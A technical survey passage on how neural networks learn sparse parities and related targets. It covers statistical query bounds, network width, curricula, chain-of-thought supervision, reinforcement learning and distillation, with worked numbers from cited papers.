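For sparse parities, the statistical query bound limits a product of resources, so a learner can save on one by spending more on another. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, consider a network with $P$ parameters, trained for $T$ steps, in which an adversary may shift every gradient coordinate by up to $\tau$. If

$$\frac{P\,T}{\tau^2} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k},$$

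then for at least one set $S$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the first $T$ steps do not depend on $S$ at all. Since a precision of $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, the product of parameters, steps and examples must exceed roughly $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}$ for training to succeed with probability above $\delta$.

With $n = 200$ and $k = 4$ there are about 65 million possible sets, so under the bound, succeeding in half of all runs requires the product of parameters, examples and steps to be at least about 16 million. A network with 10 hidden units has about 2,000 parameters and would reach that product with 100 examples and 80 steps, which is far too few in practice. The bound is a guide to how the required resources scale and doesn't predict whether a particular network will learn.

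To show that networks can make these trades, Edelman and colleagues change the starting weights. Each hidden unit starts with weight 1 on $s$ randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest. Its first gradient then involves the majority vote of $s$ bits instead of $n$. If those $s$ bits include all of $S$, the Fourier gap is larger, and about $s^{k-1}$ examples reveal the set instead of $n^{k-1}$. But a random choice of $s$ bits includes $S$ with probability of only about $(s/n)^k$, so the network needs enough units for one of them to be lucky. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 4$, ignoring constants:

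| Nonzero starting weights per unit | Examples a lucky unit needs | Units per lucky unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 million |

The theorem for full training covers even $k$ and adds a factor of about $n^2$ to the number of examples. The paper says truncating the gradients would remove this factor. When $s$ is smaller than $k$, a lucky unit starts with weights on $s$ of the relevant bits, and training has to find only the other $k-s$. With $k = 4$ and $s = 2$, a width of order $n^2$ and about $n$ examples are enough for one gradient step to create a subnetwork that approximates the parity. The paper doesn't prove that further training would isolate this subnetwork.

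Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks with one hidden layer, using ordinary multi-pass SGD on fixed training sets of 100 to 1 million examples. They varied $n$ from 50 to 300, $k$ between 3 and 4, and width from 10 to 100,000. They ran each setting 50 times for up to 100,000 steps and counted a run as successful if its error on 10,000 new inputs was at most 10 percent. They also compared standard starting weights with sparse ones, where each unit's weights were nonzero on only two random bits.

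Wider networks succeeded at least as often as narrower ones in every setting, apart from differences small enough to be due to chance. With some training sets, increasing only the width raised the success rate from 0 to 100 percent. Initializing each unit with weights on only two input bits also helped, especially at larger $n$. These results go against the classical expectation that a network with more capacity needs more data to avoid overfitting.

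For $n = 100$ and $k = 4$, between 96 and 98 percent of runs succeeded at two of the widths with only 2,000 examples. For comparison, about 22 examples would be enough in principle to identify the set, and $n^{k-1}$ is a million. A full run with batches of 32 uses each of the 2,000 examples 1,600 times, so training needed few distinct examples but still computed 3.2 million per-example gradients.

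In some settings, the success rate fell as the training set grew and recovered only at much larger sizes. Edelman and colleagues could not explain this drop, although in preliminary tests, where it occurred depended on the weight decay.

In a smaller experiment, they looked for the lucky units by training a network of 100 units on fresh examples with $n = 50$ and $k = 5$. They kept the five units with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. These five learned quickly, but most sets of five units with new random weights did not. This is evidence of a search across units. In the online experiments of Barak and colleagues, by contrast, extra width soon stopped reducing the training time. The two findings are compatible because here width mainly reduces the number of examples needed, and sparse starting weights make the units differ more from each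 other.

Edelman and colleagues also tried wide networks on 16 tabular classification tasks, where random forests usually do well. With all the training data, their best networks had lower median error than their best random forests on seven tasks and tied on one. With 1 percent of the data, the forests were better on 14 of the 16. Width and sparse starting weights improved the networks on small data sets, but rarely enough to beat the forests.

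### Effective width

Identical hidden units give no more chances of a lucky start than a single unit. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) therefore measures a layer's effective width, which is the smallest number of functions whose weighted sums approximate every hidden unit's output to a chosen accuracy. A thousand units with nearly identical weights can have an effective width of 1.

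For networks that start with nonnegative weights, their result for sparse parities is

$$m \times R \;\approx\; n^{k-1},$$

where $m$ is the number of fresh examples, $R$ is the effective width at the start, and the relation leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on $k$. With $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, the product is 10,000. A layer with an effective width of 100 needs about 100 examples, and one with an effective width near 1 needs about 10,000.

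The lower bound comes from a link between a unit's output and its gradient. If a few functions can approximate all the outputs, then a limited number of functions can also approximate all the derivatives used in the gradient. These functions can correlate noticeably with only a few parities, so for all other parities, every gradient coordinate lies within the noise.

One construction nearly reaches the bound. It chooses pools of $s$ input bits so that, for every set $S$ and every bit in $S$, some pool contains the other $k-1$ bits of $S$. This takes about $(n/s)^{k-1}\log n$ units, and about $s^{k-1}$ examples are enough to detect the signal, so the product of the two numbers is again $n^{k-1}$, up to a factor of $\log n$.

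A wide layer can therefore be necessary for finding a parity that about $k$ units could represent.

The model assumes that the first layer does not change when the gradient has no signal above the noise. Ordinary SGD violates this assumption because sampling noise and weight decay still move the weights. The bound also uses effective width measured at a very fine accuracy, so even small differences between units affect it.

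### Using only the sign of the gradient

Online training can also come close to the query bound without a wide network. Barak and colleagues' theorem requires about $n^{k+1}$ fresh examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about $n^{k-1}$ with a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

Their network has one hidden layer with activation $(w\cdot x)^k$, first-layer weights initialized to +1 or −1, and fixed output weights of +1 or −1. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero for irrelevant weights and starts at $k!$ in absolute value for relevant ones. Each step moves a weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, but only if its gradient exceeds $0.1\,k!$ in absolute value. Weight decay also shrinks every weight at each step.

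In half of the possible sign patterns, the output weight equals the product of the signs of the relevant weights. For those units the two forces on a relevant weight cancel exactly, so it stays at +1 or −1, while the irrelevant weights shrink towards zero. In the other units all the weights shrink. After a number of steps proportional to $k\log n$, only the relevant weights of the first group remain. With $k = 2$, the surviving units come in four sign patterns, and one of each gives

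$$2(x_1+x_2)^2 - 2(x_1-x_2)^2 = 8x_1x_2 ,$$

which has the sign of the parity.

The batch size determines how many examples the gradient is averaged over. For $k = 3$ and $n = 100$, the gradient of a relevant weight is 6, but its typical size on a single example is about 520. Averaging reduces the error to 6 only after about 7,500 examples, close to $n^2 = 10{,}000$, and keeping it below that level takes many more.

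If every gradient coordinate counts as a query, about $n^{k-1}$ examples amount to about $n^k$ queries, which matches the statistical query bound up to logarithmic factors. The width grows like $5^k$ and does not depend on $n$.

The proof chooses the activation function to match $k$, so the learner has to know how many bits are relevant. Kou and colleagues also note that their method depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the inputs would spread the signal over many coordinates, and taking signs could then lose it. The method uses the available correlations more efficiently than earlier proofs did, but doesn't go below the query bound.

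The same paper lists a method that needs far fewer examples. It uses noisy dynamics in a wide network to learn a parity from a number of examples proportional to $n$, but the network's width and the number of steps both grow exponentially with $n$.

### Equalizing gradient directions

Normalizing the gradient can also shorten the plateau on a small training set. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, treat the gradient of the hidden layer as a matrix $G$, with a row for each unit and a column for each input. The singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength:

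$$G = s_1u_1v_1^\top + s_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

The method sets all the nonzero strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. The update then moves equally fast along all these directions, including the weak ones, where ordinary SGD moves slowly. The Muon optimizer, which several groups have used to train language models, makes a similar change to an average of recent gradients.

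On sparse parities, with networks of 50 or 100 hidden units and batches of 32, the training times to 95 percent accuracy were:

| $n$, $k$ | Epochs, SGD | Epochs, equalized | Seconds, SGD | Seconds, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 2 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| 100, 3 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
| 50, 4 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

Training time falls by a smaller factor than the number of epochs because each decomposition is slow to compute. An approximation that keeps only the strongest directions needs less computation and was often faster still, but it was less reliable. For $k = 4$, keeping 30 directions took 176 epochs, but keeping 40 failed to reach 95 percent. Normalizing each column of the gradient separately, which needs even less computation, also failed at $k = 4$.

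These experiments don't show how the saving changes with $n$, since each value of $k$ was tested at only one input size. The theory doesn't show this either, because it analyses a linear model with two features of very different variance. Gradient descent is slow in that model because it learns the low-variance feature slowly, and equalizing the update across directions removes the delay. With a sparse parity, the initial difficulty is instead that sampling noise hides the signal, and the equalized update amplifies weak noise as well as weak signal.

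The optimizer can also affect where training ends. In modular addition and multiplication, SGD and the equalized method moved into different regions of weight space. In the parity experiments, the two first diverged, but SGD later moved back towards the region where the equalized method had begun to generalize. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob do not explain the difference.

### Nonlinear functions of the label

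Everything so far leaves the statistical query bound for parities in place. Targets with more than two label values can be easier than their correlations suggest. Take four unknown bits and the target

$$y = z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_4+z_1z_3z_4+z_2z_3z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4 .$$

Every term has at least three bits, so the leap is 3, and $y$ has no correlation with any single bit or pair of bits. But squaring the label changes this. Pulling out the four-bit product gives $y = z_1z_2z_3z_4\,(1+z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4)$, and the square of the product is 1, so

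$$y^2 = (1+z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4)^2 = 5 + 2(z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4) + \text{products of two bits}.$$

The squared label has a correlation of 2 with each of the four bits. The values confirm it:

| Bits equal to −1 | Patterns | $y$ | $y^2$ | Average of $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 | ½ |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −½ |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 9 | −1 |

Weighted by the number of patterns, the correlation of $y$ with $z_1$ is (5 − 6 + 0 − 2 + 3)/16 = 0, and the correlation of $y^2$ with $z_1$ is (25 + 18 + 0 − 2 − 9)/16 = 2. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error of the $y^2$ correlation is about 0.25, so the four relevant bits are easy to pick out among 100. For $y$ itself, the lower bound of Abbe and colleagues limits a correlational algorithm with $Q$ queries of tolerance $\tau$ to a success probability of order $Q/(n^3\tau^2)$.

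Whether gradients contain such information depends on the loss. For a loss $\ell(f,y)$, the population gradient for weight $w_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ell'(f_w(x),y)\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right],$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to the network's output. With the squared loss, $\ell' = 2(f-y)$, so the label enters only as $y$ itself. With the absolute loss $|f-y|$, the derivative is $-1$ when the label is above the output and $+1$ when it is below.

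While the output is close to zero, the gradient of the absolute loss therefore depends on correlations with the sign of $y$. In the example, the sign is −1 in the second and last rows and +1 in the others, and its correlation with $z_1$ is (1 − 2 + 0 − 2 + 1)/16 = −⅛. The relevant bits are visible in the first gradient even though the label is not squared.

With the absolute loss, any statistical query about labels with finitely many values can in principle be computed from gradients. Suppose a network outputs a constant just below some value $v$, and then one just above it. The two gradients differ only on examples whose label is $v$, so subtracting them isolates those examples. A general query is a sum of such terms, one for each value. This construction requires networks with suitable outputs and derivatives, so an ordinary training run may not use all the information that gradients can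 contain.

None of this helps with a parity, because correlational queries are already as powerful as general ones when the labels are ±1. The square of the label, for instance, is always 1, so it adds no information. Changing the loss can rescale the signal or alter how the weights move later, but it cannot reveal a relevant bit that the correlations don't.

### A second pass over the same examples

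Reusing examples can have the same effect as changing the loss. Consider one hidden unit with activation function $\phi$, weights $w$ and output weight 1, in a network whose output is still close to zero. Under the squared loss, a step on the example $(x,y)$ adds $\eta\,y\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,x$ to the weights, where $\eta$ absorbs the constant factor. Since $x\cdot x = n$ for bits, the unit's input on the same example moves from $w\cdot x$ to

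$$w\cdot x + \eta\,n\,y\,\phi'(w\cdot x).$$

The next gradient on this example contains $y\,\phi'$ evaluated at the new input. Expanding it gives the old term plus

$$\eta\,n\,y^2\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,\phi''(w\cdot x)\,x,$$

followed by terms with higher powers of $y$. With a step size of about $1/n$, these are as large as the original term. A second pass over the data can therefore detect correlations with $y^2$, even though the loss is still the squared loss. A fresh example would not produce these terms, because its label had no influence on the previous step.

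Most of the theory concerns single-index models, where the input $x$ is a vector of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers and the label depends only on $u = \theta\cdot x$ for some unit vector $\theta$ that the learner has to find. Hermite polynomials play the role that parities play for bits. They are uncorrelated polynomials of a Gaussian variable, and the first three are proportional to $u$, $u^2-1$ and $u^3-3u$.

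The information exponent is the smallest degree $p \ge 1$ whose Hermite polynomial correlates with the label $y$. The generative exponent is the smallest degree $g \ge 1$ whose Hermite polynomial correlates with some function of $y$. Since $y$ itself is one such function, $g$ is never larger than $p$. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of the generative exponent from a 2024 paper by Damian and colleagues.

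For the target $y = u^3-3u$, the information exponent is 3, because $y$ is a Hermite polynomial of degree 3 and therefore uncorrelated with the lower ones. The correlation with $u$, for instance, is $\mathbb{E}[u^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[u^2] = 3-3 = 0$. The cube of the label does correlate with $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[y^3u] = \mathbb{E}[u^{10}-9u^8+27u^6-27u^4] = 945-945+405-81 = 324 .$$

So the generative exponent is 1. A second pass supplies the $y^3$ term if the activation function has a nonzero third derivative.

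The difference matters because random starting weights have an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt n$ with $\theta$, and the useful part of the gradient is proportional to this overlap raised to the power $p-1$. The noise on one example has length about $\sqrt n$. An average over $m$ examples points towards $\theta$ more than a random vector does only when $m$ is at least about $n^{p-1}$. For $u^3-3u$ this is $n^2$, whereas procedures that use functions of the label need only about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. With $n = 100$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100.

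Chen and colleagues credit two groups, led by Dandi and by Lee, with using repeated batches for this purpose in 2024. The method works for every polynomial target, because a polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2. For a generative exponent $g$ above 2, the statistical query bound requires about $n^{g/2}$ examples, and earlier gradient methods for networks did not match it. The 2026 paper gives a gradient-based algorithm that matches the bound for every generative exponent. If only $k$ entries of $\theta$ are nonzero, with $k$ much smaller than $\sqrt n$, about $k^g$ examples suffice.

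In a simulation with $y = u^2e^{-u^2}$, whose generative exponent is 4, the number of examples needed grew roughly as $n^2$, as predicted. But the algorithm combines transformed labels or repeated data with deliberate perturbations of the weights. The result therefore shows that a gradient-based algorithm can reach the bound with a two-layer network, but doesn't establish that ordinary multi-pass SGD does.

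### Limits that remain when the procedure changes

The number of examples for finding the relevant bits or direction, up to constants and logarithms, separates the targets clearly:

| Target | One pass, squared loss | Functions of the label allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $u^3-3u$ | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| $u^2e^{-u^2}$ | $n^3$ | $n^2$ |
| Four-bit example above | $n^2$ | at most $n$ |
| Parity of $k\ge3$ bits | $n^{k-1}$ | $n^{k-1}$ |

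The values for bits in the first column follow the leap conjecture. The values for the top three targets are as high as they are partly because training combines a single pass with the squared loss. For the parity, both columns are the same and apply to a narrow network. A wide network that reuses its data can learn from fewer examples, but it needs more units and steps, since the number of queries stays of order $n^k$.

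Leap also matters outside neural networks. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) studies a method that repeatedly fits a kernel predictor and gives more weight to the input coordinates that mattered in the fit. With slightly more than $n$ examples, the method learns the leap-1 part of a sparse polynomial in a fixed number of rounds. For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_3x_4x_6$, that part is the first three terms. The last term adds two new variables at once, and the guarantee covers it only with slightly more than $n^2$ examples.

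The count of $n^k$ queries applies only to learners that rely on averages over uniformly random inputs. Gaussian elimination avoids it by combining individual noiseless examples. Changing the input distribution can also avoid it, because the parity of a few of the relevant bits may then correlate with the label.

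## Curricula and intermediate steps: making a hard parity learnable

The statistical query bound for parities assumes uniform inputs. Suppose instead that the bits are still independent but each has mean $\mu$. As in the Fourier gap calculation, $x_i\,\chi_S(x)$ is a parity of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is relevant and of $k+1$ bits if it is not. The covariance between a relevant bit and the label is therefore

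$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu\cdot\mu^{k} \;=\; \mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2),$$

and for an irrelevant bit it is $\mu^{k+1}-\mu\cdot\mu^k = 0$. With $k = 3$ and $\mu = 0.5$, where each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, the covariance is 0.1875 for relevant bits and zero for the rest. On uniform inputs it is zero for both. With 1,000 examples the sampling error is about 0.03, so three relevant bits stand out clearly among 100.

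This difference also appears in the gradients, even for a linear model. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for each bit's weight has the same size as that bit's raw correlation with the label, which is 0.25 for a relevant bit and 0.0625 for an irrelevant one, so the Fourier gap is again 0.1875.

### A mixture that exposes the relevant bits

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, showed how to create such correlations for odd $k$ without biasing any single bit. Half of their examples are uniform. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits stay uniform. Because $k$ is odd, the label there equals every relevant bit. Each bit still has mean zero, but each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, regardless of $k$.

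A network must still learn the parity to reach high accuracy on this mixture. Copying one relevant bit gives 75 percent accuracy, and a network can only do better by getting more of the uniform half right. A network that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mixture errs on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of uniform inputs.

Daniely and Malach prove that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer of $r$ units can learn these parities. The first step erases the starting weights. In enough of the units it leaves nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and almost nothing elsewhere, and later steps combine these units into the parity. After $T$ steps, the error is at most of order

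$$\frac{k^{10}}{r}+\frac{k^8}{\sqrt r}+\frac{rk}{\sqrt n}+\frac{k^2\sqrt r}{T}.$$

For this to be small, $r$ must be well above $k^{16}$ and $n$ well above $k^{34}$, so the theorem describes only enormous inputs.

They also prove that linear methods fail on the same data. If a linear model uses $q$ fixed features with values between −1 and 1 and a weight vector of norm at most $B$, its hinge loss is at least $\tfrac12 - \sqrt q\,B/(2^k\sqrt2)$ for at least one hidden set, provided $k \le n/16$. For $k = 20$, a loss below ¼ on every hidden set requires $\sqrt q\,B$ to exceed about 370,000.

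Their experiment used strips of handwritten digits, and the models had to classify the sum of the digits as even or odd. With one digit per strip, linear models did almost as well as a network of 512 ReLU units. With three digits, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy and the linear models barely beat chance. Every digit in the strip counted, so the experiment tested the advantage of a trained hidden layer but not the search for a hidden subset of relevant digits.

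### From biased to uniform inputs

Generating Daniely and Malach's examples requires knowing $S$. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, avoid this requirement by giving all $n$ bits the same bias. Their method is a curriculum, in which training moves from easier examples to harder ones.

The right amount of bias depends on $k$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $k = 20$, the covariance is only about 0.0000014. It is largest when $\mu^2 = (k-1)/(k+1)$, which for $k = 20$ gives $\mu \approx 0.95$ and a covariance of 0.037. A bias this strong also gives partial credit for partly correct guesses. Two parities over $S$ and $S'$ have a correlation of $\mu$ raised to the number of bits that belong to exactly one of the sets. For guesses of 20 bits:

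| Correct bits in the guess | Agreement with the label, uniform inputs | Agreement, $\mu = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 50% | 95% |
| 15 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56% |

But training only on such biased inputs doesn't teach a network the parity, because the network can fit them all and still do no better than chance on uniform inputs. With $n = 100$ and $\mu = 0.95$, a typical biased input has two or three bits equal to −1, while a typical uniform input has about 50. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore use a biased phase to find the relevant bits and a uniform phase to learn how the label depends on them.

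They prove two theorems for two-layer networks and even $k$. In both proofs, the first layer trains on one biased batch, and the output weights then train on uniform examples. The total computation is of order $n^{19}$ with the hinge loss, and of order $n^3k^8$ with a less common loss that subtracts the average label and the average output before comparing them. Neither exponent of $n$ grows with $k$, whereas gradient methods of limited precision need on the order of $n^{ck}$ operations, for some constant $c$, when all inputs are uniform. At $n = 100$ and $k = 20$, ignoring constants, the hinge-loss bound is $10^{38}$ and the other is about $3\times10^{16}$. There are about $5\times10^{20}$ candidate sets, so at this size the hinge-loss bound shows no advantage over checking every set.

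Ordinary training did much better than that bound. Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network of 100 ReLU units with SGD on the squared loss, for $n = 100$ and $k = 20$. The first phase used biased inputs with $\mu = 0.95$ and lasted until the network had converged. The network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs with this curriculum, but was still at chance after 25,000 epochs without it. The error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout the biased phase and dropped quickly after the switch to uniform training inputs. This is another example of hidden progress, but here the experimenter decides how long the plateau lasts. When the bias shrank gradually instead, the error fell slowly, without a plateau.

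They also varied the starting bias for a parity of 10 bits out of 100. Training was fastest when most bits had the same value. It took over 100,000 steps when the inputs were close to uniform, and also at the most extreme settings, where 99.9 percent of bits were equal. At that bias, all ten relevant bits have their usual value in 99 percent of examples, which probably explains the slow training.

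The biased phase helps only if the same rule holds on biased and uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel construct targets, called Hamming mixtures, for which it doesn't. The label is the parity of one set of bits when the number of +1 bits in the input is at most some threshold, and the parity of a second, disjoint set when it is higher. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ and the threshold is 375. If each bit is +1 with probability 1/4, an input has about 250 such bits, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the network learns the first set in the biased phase. Uniform inputs have about 500, so almost all their labels come from the second set, which the network has to find from scratch.

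"A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities" proves that for every curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture on which polynomial-size fully connected networks trained by noisy gradient descent stay near chance. It conjectures that shifting the input bias gradually would work, because the curriculum would then pass through every level of bias.

### Curricula and solution volume

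A curriculum over inputs changes neither the network nor the weight settings that compute the parity exactly. Guess and Check would gain nothing from the order of the examples, and it would lose some information from biased ones. An example with $\mu = 0.95$ rules out a set with 19 of the 20 correct bits only about 5 percent of the time, compared with half the time for a uniform example. The volume of solutions therefore does not easily explain why biased examples are better for gradient descent, whereas the partial correlations explain it directly.

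The experiments don't isolate the effect of order, however. The runs with a curriculum used biased examples that the other runs didn't, and Cornacchia and Mossel leave it to future work to compare the two on the same distribution. Daniely and Malach's mixture has no order, which suggests that the correlations matter more than the order. The method also needs labels for inputs from a distribution the trainer chooses, but in most applications the data set is fixed.

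As with any parity learned from fresh examples, these results are about whether and how fast training finds the rule, not which rule it would arrive at if several fit the data.

### Writing out partial parities

Another way to expose a hidden parity is to label its intermediate results. Language models often write out the steps of a solution, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyse this approach for parities where $k$ is a power of two. The chain multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, until one product remains. For $k = 8$, it contains four products of two bits, two products of four bits and the final answer, or $k-1 = 7$ labels in total.

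Each of these labels is a parity of two earlier entries, whatever the size of $k$. Kim and Suzuki use a one-layer transformer that takes a weighted average $z$ of all earlier entries and applies a fixed function with value −1 at 0 and +1 at ±1. If the weight is split equally between two entries, this function turns their average into their product, so training has to put the weight on the right two.

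At the start, the weights are equal over all $N$ earlier entries. Near zero the fixed function is a constant plus a multiple of $z^2$, so for a label $x_ax_b$, the gradient for the weight on entry $j$ contains the term

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_ax_b\cdot x_j\cdot z\big].$$

If $j$ is $a$, the product leaves $x_b$, which has weight $1/N$ in $z$, and the term equals $1/N^2$. The term has the same value if $j$ is $b$, and its average is zero for every other entry. The signal is therefore of order $1/n^2$ even if $k$ is as large as $n$, while the final label alone gives a signal that shrinks exponentially.

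Kim and Suzuki prove that one gradient step on slightly more than $n^2$ examples is enough to learn any such parity. The result assumes teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own.

Their matching lower bound, for training on final answers only, shows that no polynomial number of steps is enough when the number of examples is exponential in $n$. The bound is much weaker for data sets of polynomial size, because on a finite sample different parities have small accidental correlations that give some information about the target. With $n^{15}$ examples, it excludes only runs of fewer than about $n$ steps. In both cases, the bound assumes that an adversary can choose the errors in the gradient.

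Without teacher forcing, a wrong early step spoils the later ones. An untrained step almost always outputs −1, because the average of many bits is close to zero. Kim and Suzuki therefore run the model on extra unlabelled inputs and set a level's output to zero whenever an entry at the level below still outputs this constant. They also round the weights to whole numbers after each update. The model then learns one level per update, so it needs $\log_2 k$ updates, or five for $k = 32$.

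They tested smaller learning rates on 100,000 examples with $n = 64$. For $k = 32$ the results over 350 epochs were:

| Training signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No progress; output stayed near zero |
| All steps, model's own chain | Early steps improved, final answer stayed at chance |
| All steps, teacher forcing | Learned the parity |
| All steps, own chain with consistency check | Learned the parity, level by level |

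Adding layers didn't help the model that trained on final answers.

Training on intermediate steps gives weaker evidence about optimization and volume than the input curriculum does, because the network now has to produce different outputs. Training on answers alone fails even though it accepts at least as many solutions, since weights that get every step right also get the answer right. In that respect, the result counts against a volume explanation. But the additional labels also make the problem easy for other methods. With $n = 64$ and $k = 32$, each step depends on one of at most 4,371 pairs of earlier entries, and a search could check the pairs separately for each step. Random guessing would also succeed if it worked on one step at a time.

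### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Developers usually train models to write chains of thought with supervised fine-tuning, which compares the model's output with a correct chain, or reinforcement learning, which rewards chains the model generates. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, by Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), compares the two methods on the same pairwise tree and a similar one-layer transformer.

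Lyu and colleagues use a version of reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately. The reward compares each new entry with the correct product of the two entries the model generated before, even if those were wrong. A later step can therefore learn which two entries to multiply while earlier steps are still producing wrong ones. They prove that the model can learn the whole chain in a single update. With 20 input bits and a step size of 3, their formula for the first level implies that one update raises the attention on each relevant bit from 0.05 to 0.489, where 0.5 is ideal.

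Fine-tuning without teacher forcing instead learns one level per update. The labels for later steps come from the true input, so they are uncorrelated with the entries a model generates from wrong earlier steps. Once the first level is correct, the correlations for the second level appear, and so on. This resembles a staircase function, except that the training labels supply the steps. Lyu and colleagues get this behaviour without Kim and Suzuki's consistency check, and their proofs also cover AND and OR over a hidden set.

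The two methods differ here in their supervision. Fine-tuning with teacher forcing learns all steps at once, as does reinforcement learning with step rewards. If the step rewards instead compare the model's output with labels computed from the input, reinforcement learning can also learn step by step. If the only reward is for the final answer, the variance bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies to the gradient of the expected reward, so a random parity is again hard to learn.

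A test with $n = 20$, $k = 16$ and 50,000 examples matched the theory. The first reinforcement learning gradient had the right sign at every position in all four levels, while the first fine-tuning gradient was nonzero only at the first level. However, both the theory and the test use an attention mask that lets each level attend only to the one before it, so the model doesn't have to learn that structure. At the last level, it only has to select between two entries.

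### Revealing part of the solution

If only complete solutions earn a reward, showing the model the beginning of a solution can make the reward reachable. A model that gets each of 16 steps right with probability ½ completes the chain once in 65,536 attempts on average. Given the first 15 steps, it succeeds half the time. It can then practise the last two steps, then the last three, and so on.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, designed a task called chain-of-parities to test this. For input bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model must write pairs $y_i, z_i$, where $y_i$ is a free choice and, in ±1 notation,

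$$z_i = z_{i-1}\,x_i\,y_i, \qquad z_0 = 1 .$$

To learn this from written solutions, the model must find a parity of three bits at each step. When it instead generates the last pair itself from a revealed prefix, its samples include both values of $y_n$ with everything else fixed, and $z_n$ must flip whenever $y_n$ does to be correct. The model can learn this dependence first, leaving only the two-bit parity $z_{n-1}x_n$. According to Amani and colleagues, the number of examples needed then falls from about $n^2$ to about $n$.

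Their method, AdaBack, adjusts the share of the solution it reveals separately for each example. When the average reward on an example reaches a threshold, AdaBack reveals less of that solution next time, and when the reward falls short, it reveals more. They tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, with $n = 16$ and 1,024 training examples. All methods started from a model fine-tuned on these examples. A fully correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

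AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. Standard reinforcement learning stayed at 0.1, so it learned only the format. R3, an earlier method that also reveals partial solutions but doesn't adapt to the model's progress, reached 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. Partial solutions therefore seem to make the task learnable, and adapting their length makes learning much faster.

The argument about sample sizes is informal. For $n = 16$, $n^2$ is 256, well below the 1,024 examples available, so the count alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning failed. But by the last step there are 47 earlier bits to choose from, and $47^2$ is about 2,200, which is more than the number of examples. Amani and colleagues also report gains on mathematics benchmarks, but none for models that had already received instruction training or had seen most of the problem types in pretraining.

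### Learning from a half-trained teacher

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). A fully trained teacher gives the student no new information on a parity, because its outputs are just the labels. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues found in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) that a teacher partway through training can be more useful, even though it is less accurate.

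In one experiment, a teacher with 50,000 hidden units was trained on a parity with $n = 100$ and $k = 6$. Its accuracy rose sharply after about 10 million steps. During this rise, its outputs correlated much more strongly with the six relevant bits than with the others, and the correlations faded as training continued. The network may have found the relevant bits before it could combine them correctly. Its output would then be some other function of those bits, and most such functions correlate with single bits.

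The student, which had 100 hidden units, learned from one intermediate version of the teacher for a million steps and then from the final version. It reached 100 percent accuracy when the intermediate version came from 10.2 million steps, in the middle of the rise, but not when it came from 9.7 million steps, at the beginning, or 10.8 million, at the end. Panigrahi and colleagues made the teacher's outputs almost identical to hard labels, so the student could not have benefited from the teacher's degrees of confidence.

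They also prove that a suitable intermediate teacher has a correlation of at least order $1/k$ with every relevant bit. For $k = 6$, detecting a correlation of 1/6 among 100 bits takes a few hundred examples, ignoring constants. A student of moderate width trained online needs on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples, or 10 billion, to learn from the final teacher or from the data.

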